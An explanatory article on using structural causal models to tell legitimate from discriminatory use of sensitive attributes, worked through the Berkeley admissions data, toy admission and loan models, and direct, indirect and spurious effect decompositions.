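# Causal models for separating legitimate from illegitimate use of sensitive information in decisions

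## Structural causal models and what statistics alone cannot settle

A structural causal model is a set of equations that describes how each variable in a situation gets its value from its causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave these models their present form, and researchers now use them to study decisions about people, such as who gets a university place, a job, a loan or parole. Law and ordinary morality restrict the use of certain facts in these decisions, including a person's race, sex, religion or pregnancy. Such facts are called sensitive attributes (or often, in law, "protected" ones). A sensitive attribute can affect a decision by several routes. An employer may read it on the application form and act on it, weigh schooling that it has shaped, or rely on a first name or postcode that reveals it. Most people would not judge all these routes alike, and a causal model represents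 each one separately so that people can argue about them one at a time.

### The Berkeley figures

The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. The university admitted men at a higher rate than women, which raises the question of whether it used applicants' sex illegitimately.

In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell examined 12,763 applications to 101 departments at their own university. The university admitted 3,738 of 8,442 men (about 44 per cent) and 1,494 of 4,321 women (about 35 per cent). They calculated that 277 more women would have been admitted if sex and admission had been unrelated. They used "bias" to mean only an association between sex and decision too strong to be chance, and "discrimination" to mean a decision influenced by the applicant's sex when sex was immaterial to the qualifications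 for entry. The campus totals showed bias, but it was still unclear whether they showed discrimination.

The gap in these totals is just under 10 percentage points. Writers on causal fairness usually quote 14 points instead, and that figure comes from a smaller set of data, the six largest departments. There 1,198 of 2,691 men (44.5 per cent) and 557 of 1,835 women (30.4 per cent) got in, by the counts in the University of Toronto's *Results*, a page of statistical output. A teaching page drawn from a statistics textbook, the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, breaks the six departments down:

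| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted | Women applying | Men applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 63% | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments. About half the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, while more than nine in ten women applied to the other four, which rejected most of theirs. Weighting the departments identically for both sexes gives admission rates of 39 per cent for men and 43 per cent for women, according to the University of Pennsylvania page. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

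Bickel and colleagues found the same pattern across the campus. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English but 2 per cent of those to mechanical engineering, and the departments that women favoured tended to be harder to enter. Of the 85 departments that could be compared, four showed a statistically significant shortfall of women and six a shortfall of men. After adjusting for department, they counted 60 more women admitted than expected. They concluded that the admissions committees seemed fair on the whole, and they attributed the aggregate gap to earlier screening, in which upbringing and schooling had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. This conclusion depends on the assumption that men and women applying in the same field were equally qualified. They stated this assumption openly and thought it very hard to test.

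### The parts of a causal model

Their reasoning is already causal, since it separates sex acting on the committee from sex acting on the choice of department. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, turn it into a toy model small enough to work by hand. Following Pearl, they define a structural causal model as four things taken together, ⟨V, U, F, P(U)⟩:

- U is a set of background variables, whose values come from factors outside the model.
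- V is the set of modelled variables, whose values the model itself determines.
- F is a set of equations, one for each modelled variable, of the form vᵢ ← fᵢ(pa(vᵢ), uᵢ). Here pa(vᵢ) stands for the "parents" of Vᵢ, the other modelled variables that enter its equation, and uᵢ for the background variables that do.
- P(U) is a probability distribution over the background variables.

The left-pointing arrow marks an instruction, not an algebraic equality, so the equation cannot be reversed. An applicant's sex may help determine which department they apply to, but not the reverse.

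In the toy model, X is sex (1 for male, 0 for female), D is the department (1 for science, 0 for arts and humanities) and Y is the decision (1 for admission). Each of the three background variables is a number drawn independently and evenly from between 0 and 1. The equations are:

X ← 1 if U_X < 0.5, otherwise 0

D ← 1 if U_D < 0.5 + λX, otherwise 0

Y ← 1 if U_Y < 0.1 + αX + βD, otherwise 0

An applicant's sex (X) is equally likely to be male or female, the probability of applying to science (D) is 0.5 + λX, and the probability of admission is 0.1 + αX + βD. Plečko and Bareinboim interpret U_D as the applicant's inclination towards science and U_Y as the impression left at interview, with lower values meaning a better impression. The coefficient λ measures how much more likely men are to choose science, β how much easier science is to enter, and α how much the committee favours men because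 they are men. Each draw of the three background variables represents one person, because the equations then determine that person's sex, choice of subject and admission result.

The discussion below uses two settings of the coefficients. In model A, which Plečko and Bareinboim treat as the true model, α = 0, β = 0.7 and λ = 0.2, and the committee ignores sex. Model B uses the same equations with α = 0.05, β = 0.45 and λ = 0.2, and its committee gives every man an extra five points.

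A causal graph shows such a model without its formulas. It has one node for each modelled variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first appears in the second's equation, here X → D, X → Y and D → Y. A two-headed dashed arrow joins two variables that share a background cause. An arrow only allows for an influence, so the same graph fits both models even though α is zero in A. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger assumption because it rules out any such influence, so most of what an analyst assumes in drawing a graph lies in the missing arrows.

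### Interventions and counterfactuals

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. The assumption that one equation can be changed without changing the others is called modularity.

Setting a variable to a value differs from observing that value. In model B, 57.9 per cent of the people who apply to science get in. If every applicant had to apply to science, written do(D = 1), 57.5 per cent would get in. The rates differ because 58 per cent of those who choose science are men and the committee favours men, so part of the science applicants' success comes from that preference rather than from their choice of science. The difference is tiny here because α is tiny, but in real data it can be large enough to reverse a conclusion.

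A counterfactual is more demanding because it concerns what would have happened to one particular person. An example is whether a woman rejected by an arts department would have been admitted if she had been a man. Answering this with the model takes three steps, which textbooks call abduction, action and prediction.

1. Infer her background variables from what happened. She chose arts, so her U_D is at least 0.5. The department rejected her, so her U_Y is at least 0.1.
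2. Change the attribute: replace the equation for X by X = 1.
3. Recompute everything downstream, using the background values from step 1.

In model A, she would now choose science if her U_D is below 0.7, which has a probability of 40 per cent. A science department would then admit her with a probability of 78 per cent, because her U_Y lies between 0.1 and 1 and the threshold is 0.8. If she still chose arts, she would face the same threshold with the same interview and be rejected again. Her overall chance of admission would therefore be 0.40 × 0.78, or about 31 per cent. In model B, the same steps give 26 per cent. If we knew her background variables exactly, the answer would be yes or no instead of a probability. With U_D = 0.6 and U_Y = 0.5, for instance, model A admits her as a man and rejects her as a woman.

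We cannot confirm such a figure from records, because nobody goes through admissions both as a woman and as a man. Even a perfect experiment might not help. Suppose the committee in model A ranked men's interviews in reverse order, comparing 1 − U_Y with the threshold. All admission rates would stay the same, as would the rates we would see if we assigned people to a sex or a department. Yet the woman's chance of admission as a man would rise from 31 to 42 per cent, because it depends on the model's equations and not only on these rates. Under a general result that Plečko and Bareinboim cite, the causal hierarchy theorem, we can almost never recover counterfactual probabilities from observed data alone, however plentiful.

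### Two committees with the same gap

Now compute the gap in admission rates. Half the women apply to arts, where their chance is 0.1, and half to science, where it is 0.1 + β, so women as a group get in at a rate of 0.1 + β/2. Men apply to science at a rate of 0.5 + λ and receive the bonus α everywhere, which gives 0.1 + α + (0.5 + λ)β. Subtracting the one from the other leaves

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) − P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = α + λβ.

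For model A this is 0 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and for model B it is 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.14. The two committees produce the same 14-point gap, although only the committee in model B uses sex.

| Chance of admission | Women, arts | Men, arts | Women, science | Men, science | All women | All men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 10% | 80% | 80% | 45% | 59% |
| Model B | 10% | 15% | 55% | 60% | 32.5% | 46.5% |

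The overall rates in the last two columns differ only because both models start from the same constant of 0.1. If the constant in model B were 0.225, its rates would also be 45 and 59 per cent. Someone who saw only sex and admission could not then tell the two models apart.

Plečko and Bareinboim make the contrast starker by setting model A against a rival with α = 0.14 and β = 0, in which the department counts for nothing and the whole gap is a bonus for being male. They imagine a lawsuit in which the plaintiffs' analysts present this rival to the court as the university's real procedure. The 14 points fit it perfectly, though in the story it is false. Their general statement is that the raw gap can differ from zero even where direct use of sex is absent, and likewise where influence through other variables is absent, because the gap lumps every kind of association together. (How to divide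 it into parts is the business of a later section.)

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Setting α = −0.09 in model B removes the gap. The committee then satisfies demographic parity (equal rates of favourable decisions across groups), even though it penalises every man by nine points in every department.

In this toy example, recording the department is enough to distinguish the two models. In model A, men and women who apply to the same kind of department have the same chance of admission, while in model B men's chance is five percentage points higher in both kinds. Bickel and colleagues made essentially this comparison. It works here because each variable in the toy model has its own independent background cause.

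### When department and admission share a hidden cause

Comparing men and women within a department can mislead if an unrecorded trait affects both which department people choose and whether they are admitted, because the men and women compared may differ in that trait. Suppose half of the men and half of the women applying to a university are well prepared in mathematics, which nobody records. All the men apply to science, but only the well-prepared women do. The science committee ignores sex and admits 80 per cent of well-prepared applicants and 40 per cent of the rest. It therefore admits 80 per cent of the women and 60 per cent of the men, which looks like prejudice against men. If the committee instead lowered every woman's chance of admission by 20 percentage points, it would admit 60 per cent of each sex. The department would then look fair, even though it admitted 80 per cent of well-prepared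 men and only 60 per cent of equally prepared women.

The statistician William Kruskal raised an objection of this kind with Bickel in the 1970s, using the applicant's state of residence as the hidden cause. In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) note that later work on fairness constantly cites Berkeley but, to their knowledge, never addresses Kruskal's objection. They apply it to the six-department data. If department and admission may share a hidden cause, equal admission rates within departments are no longer the right test. Instead, they test a set of inequalities that the observed frequencies must satisfy if sex has no direct influence on admission. A violation would have been evidence against the university, but they drew a million sets of frequencies compatible with the data and found no violation in any of them. They conclude that fairness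 is "undecidable" from these data, because models with and without direct discrimination both fit. That conclusion seems right, and it is weaker than the 1975 finding that cleared the university.

The argument has a smaller gap even without hidden causes. Unequal admission rates within departments would prove that sex directly influences decisions, but equal rates do not prove that it has no direct influence. Bhadane and colleagues describe what amounts to a committee that tosses a fair coin for each applicant and lets the applicant's sex and department decide whether heads or tails means admission. Every applicant has a one-half chance, so the rates are equal, but sex can still determine whether a given applicant is admitted.

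### The same data from different causes

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) shows that these difficulties can remain even when analysts record every relevant variable. It writes out equations for two scenarios from a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro. The recorded variables are a sensitive attribute A, an outcome Y, two features X₁ and X₂, and the score R that predicts Y best. A and Y take the values −1 and 1. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability.

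A hypothetical bank deciding on loans illustrates the symbols. In one scenario, membership of a group (A) affects people's savings (X₁), and savings determine the probability that they repay, P(Y = 1) = σ(2X₁). X₂ is savings minus the group term, X₁ − A. The best score is R = X₁, so the bank scores applicants by their savings alone.

In the other scenario, group membership affects repayment through unrecorded channels (Y = 1 with probability σ(2A)). X₂ is a credit record, a noisy measure of repayment centred on Y, and X₁ is a composite, A + X₂. The best score is now R = A + X₂, so the bank adds a term for the group to the credit record. A person in the favoured group scores two points higher than someone in the other group with an identical record.

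For the first bank, Kilbertus and colleagues choose a distribution for savings, X₁, that makes the two scenarios match exactly. Within each group, X₁ is a mixture of two bell curves centred on A + 1 and A − 1, with weights σ(2A) and σ(−2A). The second scenario produces the same mixture without adjustment, because there X₁ equals A plus a noisy copy of Y, and Y is 1 with probability σ(2A). The chance of repayment given X₁ and A is also σ(2X₁) in both scenarios, so the joint distribution of all five quantities is identical. If X₁ is an allowed variable, meaning one that the bank may use even though group membership affects it, then the first bank does nothing wrong and the second one discriminates. From this they derive the theorem that no observational criterion, meaning a test that depends only on the joint distribution of the recorded variables, can in general determine which scenario holds.

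The word "general" matters because the match takes careful tuning. Among people with equal X₁, the first graph guarantees that group and repayment are unrelated, while in the second they are unrelated only because the numbers happen to balance. An analyst who assumes that such coincidences do not occur (the faithfulness assumption) could therefore tell the two graphs apart. Kilbertus and colleagues concede this but reply that exact balances are not unusual in this field, since people who design predictors often aim for them. The reply is persuasive for decision rules that an engineer has tuned to a statistical target, but less so for processes that nobody designed, such as the way students choose a department, where the hidden common cause is the more serious worry.

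Demographic parity depends only on the joint distribution. So does equalised odds, which requires the score to be independent of the sensitive attribute among people with the same true outcome. Any such measure has the same value for both banks, so either both pass or both fail. More records would not help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of a distribution that the two scenarios share. An experiment that changed people's X₁ would distinguish the scenarios, because it would alter repayment in the first but not in the second. Knowing how the bank compiled the X₁ column, or reading the formula for the score, would also distinguish them. A fairness measure computed from observed data can still show that there is a disparity to explain, as the Berkeley totals did, but deciding whether the disparity is discrimination requires assumptions about the equations that produced it.

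## Where the sensitive attribute sits in the model

In the Berkeley equations, an applicant's sex has its own background variable, and no arrow points into sex. An analyst could instead let the attribute share causes with other facts about a person, leave it out of the model and include only the field that a decision system reads, or replace it with what somebody recorded or perceived. The analyst has to choose before measuring anything, and the choice limits which routes from the attribute to the decision the model can show.

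### An attribute with and without shared causes

Treating the sensitive attribute as an independent background variable makes the mathematics easy. If nothing affects both sex and admission, for example, the whole difference between men's and women's admission rates is an effect of sex, and observing X = x gives the same rates as setting do(X = x). *Achieving non-discrimination in prediction* (2017) assumes that the sensitive attribute has no causes in the model, to keep its theorems short, and adds that the assumption is easy to relax. The assumption is fairly safe for sex, since whatever determines a baby's sex has little to do with its parents' income or address. It is much less safe for religion or ethnicity, which parents tend to pass on along with wealth, language and place.

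*Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2017) gives an example in which it is wrong to assume that the sensitive attribute has no causes. An imaginary company hires only people with higher education. In its society, education makes people less religious, so believers have less schooling on average and the company hires fewer of them. Religion has no effect on hiring, because an applicant who lost their faith would have the same schooling and get the same decision. But if the model doesn't allow religion to have causes, the analyst has to explain its correlation with education by drawing an arrow from religion to education, and the hiring gap then appears as an effect of religion.

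Researchers disagree about whether an association that comes from a common cause counts as discrimination. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) gives an example in which a candidate's wealth affects both their political beliefs and the outcome, and concludes that the resulting correlation should not count as discrimination. Zhang and Bareinboim class the same pattern as indirect discrimination, with cases like redlining in mind, where banks and insurers deny services to districts that differ in racial composition. Including the common cause in a causal model shows where the association comes from, but does not settle whether the decision-maker may rely on the association.

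### The standard fairness model

An analyst rarely knows how every pair of variables is related. Zhang and Bareinboim gave the name "standard fairness model" to a template that asks for less, and Plečko and Bareinboim later built their framework on it. The analyst only has to sort the variables into four groups:

- X is the sensitive attribute.
- Z is the set of confounders, which X does not affect.
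- W is the set of mediators, which X may affect.
- Y is the outcome.

Arrows run from X to W and Y, from Z to W and Y, and from W to Y. A two-headed dashed arrow joins X and Z. Zhang and Bareinboim instead draw an arrow from Z to X, but consider the dashed one equally valid. Z and W can each contain many variables or none. In the Berkeley model, Z is empty and W contains only the department.

Plečko and Bareinboim apply the template to COMPAS, a tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, use to predict whether people released on parole will reoffend within two years. Race is X, and age and sex make up Z. W contains juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge. The tool rated non-White people high-risk nine percentage points more often than White people. This grouping of variables lets an analyst ask how much of the gap comes from criminal records and how much from differences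 in age, without deciding whether juvenile offences influence the later charge.

The dashed arrow between race and age may reflect selection, since neither causes the other. People enter these records only through the justice system, and if it draws in young people of one race more readily than young people of another, race and age will be associated in the records even if they are unrelated in the county. Bhadane and colleagues mention that hidden selection could also alter the Berkeley graph, but they conclude that allowing for it would not change their verdict of "undecidable".

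The template is still in use. *PopResume* (2026) applies it to résumé screeners built on language models, and *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) adopts it because it requires less modelling and leaves the structure within Z and W unspecified.

Between the groups, however, the missing arrows represent strong assumptions. X does not affect Z, and nothing in W or Y affects X or Z. Of the six pairs of groups, only X and Z may share a hidden cause. The unrecorded mathematical preparation in the previous section violates this last assumption because it affected both the choice of department (W) and admission (Y). Bhadane and colleagues note that hidden causes of this kind are a common worry in studies of mediators.

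If all the assumptions hold, comparing people with the same Z removes every association between X and Y that X does not cause:

P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y = y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z).

An analyst who puts a variable in the wrong group will get a wrong number, and the data cannot reveal the mistake. Zhang and Bareinboim point out that the template does not require any of the four groups to be independent of one another, so it can fit any data on X, Z, W and Y.

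### Moving zip code between the groups

Suppose a lender approves 70 per cent of applicants from the north of a city and 30 per cent from the south, whatever their race. Three-quarters of the White applicants and one-quarter of the Black applicants live in the north. The lender therefore approves 60 per cent of White applicants and 40 per cent of Black applicants.

If the analyst places zip code in W, the model assumes that race affects where people live. Changing applicants' race would then change their chances of living in the north, so the whole 20-point gap is an effect of race that runs through address. If the analyst places zip code in Z, changing applicants' race would change neither where they live nor their chances of approval. The effect of race is then zero, and the 20-point gap is a spurious association. The lender's conduct and the records are the same in both cases, and a comparison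 within either half of the city would confirm that the lender makes no direct use of race. But a court that forbade indirect effects and tolerated spurious ones would rule against the lender only if the analyst placed zip code in W.

The template's inventors have sorted such variables both ways. Plečko and Bareinboim list zip code as an example of a confounder and education as an example of a mediator. In the example of the religious applicants, Zhang and Bareinboim put education among the confounders (Z), because it affects belief, and address among the mediators (W), because believers move closer to their places of worship. Both sortings are sound, because the right group depends on how the variable came about in the society in question.

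Zip code is hard to place because it can belong in both groups. Where landlords turn people away because of race, an adult's address is partly an effect of race. The district where a person was born, like race, comes from the family. An analyst who has both facts can put the birth district in Z and the current address in W. If the analyst has only the current address and puts it in W, the birth district becomes a hidden link between race and address, and the template has no dashed arrow between those two.

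### The attribute as an input

All these models describe people's lives as well as the decision. An auditor who wants to know only what a decision system does can draw the boundary more tightly. Datta, Sen and Tschantz (2018), in *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination*, separate a person's actual attribute from the input node that represents it. Writing X and A for the actual sensitive attribute and the person's other attributes, and adding "in" for the corresponding inputs, their model is:

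X_in ← X

A_in ← A

O ← s(X_in, A_in)

Here s is the system and O is its output. X and A are background variables, so they have no equations for an intervention to replace. An intervention in this model can therefore change X_in, the value that the system receives, but not the person's race. Datta and colleagues want this restriction because they find it hard to make sense of changing someone's race. They add that such a change would probably bring a different spouse, address and job, which would take the analysis far from the system under study. Under do(X_in = x), the applicant keeps the same address and job.

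X and A can still be associated through the distribution of the background variables, so groups can get different results even from a system that ignores X_in. Datta and colleagues prove that when X and A are independent, changing the input and comparing the groups give the same answer. X and A are seldom independent in real populations, so the two methods can disagree. The model also does not explain why the groups differ in A.

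The equation X_in ← X assumes that the record is correct. A form may contain an error, and an interviewer sees a name, a face and clothing instead of a religion. To allow for this, an analyst can give the recorded or perceived value an equation of its own, with the real attribute as only one of its causes. Suppose an employer rejects everyone it takes to be Muslim and mistakes a Sikh applicant for one. A model that contains only people's real religion would show a penalty for being Sikh. A model with a separate node for perceived religion would place the penalty where the employer does, on seeming Muslim. (Some writers argue that perception is the only thing an experimenter could change in any case, a claim that needs its own discussion.)

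### A regulated bank

In *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, Chockler and Halpern (2022) consider a bank that uses software to decide on loans and needs a regulator's approval.

1. The regulator names the sensitive variables, usually those that the law lists.
2. The bank collects facts about each applicant, from an application form and perhaps from the web. These are the data variables. The bank must ask for the sensitive facts even if it will not use them, so the sensitive variables are among the data variables.
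3. An input rule turns the data into inputs for the bank's network. It may copy some facts unchanged and calculate other inputs from several facts.
4. The network computes the decision. Chockler and Halpern treat it as a structural causal model whose background variables are the inputs. The nodes inside the network are the modelled variables, and one of its outputs is the decision.
5. The bank asks the regulator to declare certain inputs allowed, on grounds of business necessity.

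The system is a tuple (D, X, M, A, f), where D is the set of data variables, X the sensitive variables in D, M the network, A the allowed inputs and f the input rule. The regulator can run M but not inspect its internals, and the bank has to disclose everything else.

The regulator needs to see f because a bank could hide sensitive information in a permitted input. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, the bank may use salary and convert foreign salaries into its own units. During the conversion, it replaces the last digit with 0 for men and 1 for women, so 87,325 becomes 87,320 or 87,321. The network can then base its decision entirely on gender while using only a permitted variable.

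Treating the inputs as background variables has a practical advantage because the bank has them in the applicant's file, whereas the background variables in *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) are hidden and an analyst can only estimate them. The regulator doesn't have to infer hidden traits, as the case of the rejected Berkeley applicant required, and can run the network again with different data and get a yes or a no. This is why Chockler and Halpern can require the same decision for each applicant after the change, with the allowed inputs held fixed, while other definitions require only equal probabilities.

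The drawback is that a change in a sensitive fact spreads only through the input rule and the network. If a woman types her salary into the form, changing "female" to "male" in her data does not change her salary, even if she would have earned more as a man. Her salary changes only if the input rule calculates it from gender, as it does in one of Chockler and Halpern's toy systems.

Suppose the bank's software searches social media and works out which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. In the world, religion affects which holidays people celebrate, but in the bank's system, "holidays celebrated" gets its value from posts the applicant has already written. When the regulator changes the applicant's religion in the data, the posts stay the same, and so do the holidays and the decision. The bank could turn away everyone who celebrates Passover and still pass a test that varies only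 religion. Its engineers may not know this is happening. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a separate statistical test for inputs that reveal sensitive facts.

### Ancestors of the sensitive attribute

A fuller model would restore the arrow from religion to holidays, but it would not reveal every proxy. The religion of an applicant's parents predicts the applicant's religion very well, but as a cause of it rather than an effect. Changing the applicant's religion in the model therefore does not change the parents' religion, or any decision based on the parents' religion.

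Chockler and Halpern's 2021 draft of *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* has the regulator supply a causal graph that contains the sensitive variables and perhaps some of their causes. It stipulates that every ancestor of a sensitive variable in the graph is sensitive too. To test the bank, the regulator changes only the sensitive variables at the top of the graph and lets the other variables change as a result. This avoids creating impossible applicants. If church attendance and religious affiliation are both sensitive, changing them separately could produce someone who is Jewish and goes to church regularly.

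The rule seems right for the parents' religion, but it can be too broad. In Zhang and Bareinboim's story, education is a cause of religion, so the rule would make education a sensitive variable, and the company could not use it in hiring unless the regulator allowed it. The published version of the bank paper drops both the rule and the regulator's graph. It keeps the example of the parents' religion and relies on the statistical test for such cases.

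### Flipping an input and changing the person

The bank's regulator changes a value in a file, while the Berkeley counterfactual changes a person and lets the consequences follow. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, sets out definitions of both operations and shows with two tiny systems that neither implies the other. An input P has influence on a system m if, for some values x of the other inputs, changing P alone changes the output:

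m(p, x) ≠ m(p′, x).

P has a total effect if setting it in the world changes the distribution of the output Ŷ, with everything that depends on P free to respond:

P(Ŷ = y | do(P = p)) ≠ P(Ŷ = y | do(P = p′)).

Tschantz uses P for a suspected stand-in for the sensitive attribute, but P can also be the attribute itself. Let P be 0 or 1, and let X₁ be one other input.

Suppose the score is P + X₁, and that in the world X₁ = −P. Changing only P from 0 to 1 in the file of someone with X₁ = 0 raises the score from 0 to 1. But if P had actually been 1 for that person, X₁ would have been −1 and the score would still have been 0. An employer might create such a system by giving members of a group one extra point to offset a test on which they score one point lower because of their group.

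Suppose the score is X₁, and that X₁ = P in the world. Changing P in the file doesn't change the score, because the system doesn't use that entry, but changing the person's actual P changes X₁ and therefore the score. The bank that uses holidays instead of religion works this way.

The case of the parents' religion needs one more system, which is not among Tschantz's examples. In this system, the score is again X₁, and P and X₁ are both copies of some earlier cause G.

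| Score | In the world | Difference between the groups | After flipping the input | After changing the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P + X₁ | X₁ = −P | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X₁ | X₁ = P | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X₁ | X₁ = G and P = G | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An auditor who flips the input learns whether the system uses the value in that field when the rest of the file stays the same. This is the relevant question when a rule forbids using the field, and Datta and colleagues connect it with the core of what American law calls disparate treatment. The test needs no theory of society because, as Tschantz notes, setting the inputs is equivalent to observing them once all of them are fixed, so the auditor only has to run the system. But the auditor may be testing combinations of inputs that no real person has, such as P = 1 and X₁ = 0 in the example of the employer's correction. The definition also counts any difference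 in output as use, however small, even if it occurs at only one combination of inputs. Tschantz warns that some machine-learning systems make slight use of almost everything they receive, so an auditor would have to rank the findings by size.

For a randomised system, the analyst must also decide whether to hold the random draw fixed. With the coin-tossing committee in the previous section, changing the attribute can reverse an individual's result without affecting anyone's chances. Tschantz associates fairness to individuals with holding the coin toss fixed, and fairness to groups with comparing the chances.

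Changing the person answers the broader question of whether having the attribute makes people's results better or worse, including through its effects on their schooling, address and income. An auditor needs this when the complaint is that a neutral-looking rule passes on disadvantages that arose elsewhere. It requires a model of the world, and it is uncertain whether zip code belongs in Z or W in that model. A result of zero can also hide two effects that cancel, so it will not satisfy someone who objects to the employer's extra point.

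A measure's name does not always show which operation an auditor has carried out. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) defines a "counterfactual flip rate" as the probability that a prediction about a transaction would change if the sensitive attribute took a reference value. The paper's graph contains mediators that respond to the attribute, so the rate includes changes that pass through them, although its name suggests flipping only an input. The paper notes that the rate does not show which pathways are responsible.

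## Splitting a disparity into direct, indirect and spurious parts

To divide an observed gap among the routes that produce it, an analyst has to change the attribute on one route and leave it unchanged on the others. Flipping an input or changing the person does not separate the routes.

### Changing one route at a time

In the toy model of Berkeley, suppose the committee treats a woman as a man, but she still applies to the department she would have chosen as a woman. Her result is Y(x₁, W(x₀)), where x₁ (male) enters the admission equation and W(x₀) is the value that the mediators, in this case the department, would take under x₀ (female). Researchers call this a nested counterfactual because it contains another counterfactual, W(x₀). Given a model, we can easily compute it by keeping her background variables, working out her department with X = 0, and then working out the decision with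 X = 1 and that department. Y(x₁) alone is the result she would have had if she had been a man throughout, including when choosing a department.

Zhang and Bareinboim used this device to define three effects, which Plečko and Bareinboim later put at the centre of their framework:

- direct effect = P(Y(x₁, W(x₀)) = 1 | x₀) − P(Y(x₀) = 1 | x₀)
- reverse indirect effect = P(Y(x₁, W(x₀)) = 1 | x₀) − P(Y(x₁) = 1 | x₀)
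- spurious effect = P(Y(x₁) = 1 | x₀) − P(Y(x₁) = 1 | x₁)

The direct effect is the change in women's admission rate if the committee treated them as men but they kept their own choice of department. The reverse indirect effect is the change in the rate women would have had as men if only their choice of department reverted to what it would have been as women. It is called "reverse" because the change runs from x₁ to x₀. The spurious effect is the difference in admission rate between the actual women and the actual men if everyone's sex were set to male. Since sex is then the same for everyone, any difference must come from confounders.

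The three effects are the steps between four admission rates: the women's actual rate, their rate if the committee treated them as men, their rate if they had been men throughout, and the men's actual rate. The direct effect follows this order, while the other two run backwards along it and so take a minus sign:

gap = direct effect − reverse indirect effect − spurious effect

This holds in every model because each intermediate rate is added once and subtracted once. A positive direct effect favours men, as does a negative indirect or spurious effect.

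| | Model A | Model B | Model B with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's admission rate | 45% | 32.5% | 36.5% |
| If the committee treated them as men | 45% | 37.5% | 41.5% |
| If they had been men throughout | 59% | 46.5% | 50.5% |
| Men's admission rate | 59% | 46.5% | 52.5% |
| Direct effect | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Reverse indirect effect | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Spurious effect | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |
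| Gap | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Models A and B have the same gap, but it splits differently. In model A, the whole gap runs through the choice of department. In model B, five points come from the committee's preference for men and nine from the choice of department. The spurious effect is zero in both because sex has its own independent background variable, so if the women had been men, they would have done exactly as well as the actual men.

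The last column adds a confounder. In a longer version of their admissions example, Plečko and Bareinboim raise the chance of admission by 0.1 for applicants over 20. Suppose that 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women are over 20, because age and sex share a background cause. Changing a woman's sex would not change her age, so it would not give her the men's advantage in age. That advantage adds 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4), or two points, to the gap, bringing it to 16 points.

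### Averages that hide effects

These definitions average over the people in group x₀. Pearl's older "natural" direct and indirect effects average over the whole population, which can hide opposing effects in different subgroups. In one of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, a start-up favours men among its younger applicants and women among its older ones, both by 20 percentage points. Half of the applicants are young, so the direct effect over the whole population is zero. But the women tend to be younger, so the direct effect among them is 3.6 points. Among younger applicants of either sex, it is 20 points. An average direct effect of zero therefore does not show that the decision ignores the attribute.

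The total gap can hide effects too. Another of their imaginary firms hires accountants by their score on a test. Women score better than men of the same age, an indirect effect that gives them an advantage of about 14 points. But the women who apply are younger than the men, and younger candidates score worse, so a spurious effect of the same size cancels the advantage and the gap in hiring is zero. Plečko and Bareinboim would judge the cancellation by why older women are scarce. It may be acceptable if women leave the profession willingly, and unfair if something drives them out.

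### Computing the parts from records

An analyst usually has records instead of equations. Under the assumptions of the standard fairness model, one formula gives all the rates that the split requires:

P(Y(a, W(b)) = 1 | X = c) = Σ_z Σ_w P(Y = 1 | X = a, z, w) · P(w | X = b, z) · P(z | X = c)

The letter a stands for the value of the attribute that affects the decision directly, b for the value that affects the mediators, and c for the group whose confounders the analyst uses. Changing one letter at a time gives the three effects:

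- direct effect = Σ_z Σ_w [P(Y = 1 | x₁, z, w) − P(Y = 1 | x₀, z, w)] P(w | x₀, z) P(z | x₀)
- reverse indirect effect = Σ_z Σ_w P(Y = 1 | x₁, z, w) [P(w | x₀, z) − P(w | x₁, z)] P(z | x₀)
- spurious effect = Σ_z P(Y = 1 | x₁, z) [P(z | x₀) − P(z | x₁)]

All the terms on the right are ordinary frequencies. They equal the counterfactual quantities only if, as the template assumes, no hidden cause links certain groups of variables, such as department and admission.

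If we grant that assumption for Berkeley's six largest departments, with department as the only mediator and no confounders, the formula reweights the admission rates. The departments admitted 557 of the 1,835 women. They would have admitted 555 if each had used its admission rate for men, so the direct effect is −0.1 percentage points. The reverse indirect effect is −14.3 points, and the choice of department accounts for the entire 14.2-point gap.

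We could instead have changed the department first. The departments admitted 1,198 of the 2,691 men. If each had admitted men at its rate for women, about 1,389 would have got in. By this calculation, being treated as a man lowers an applicant's chance of admission by 7.1 points, and choosing departments as men do raises it by 21.3. These effects also add up to 14.2 points. They differ from the earlier figures because department A, which favoured women by 20 points, received 6 per cent of the women's applications and 31 per cent of the men's. Its preference for women therefore has much more effect on the result when we weight departments by men's choices than by women's.

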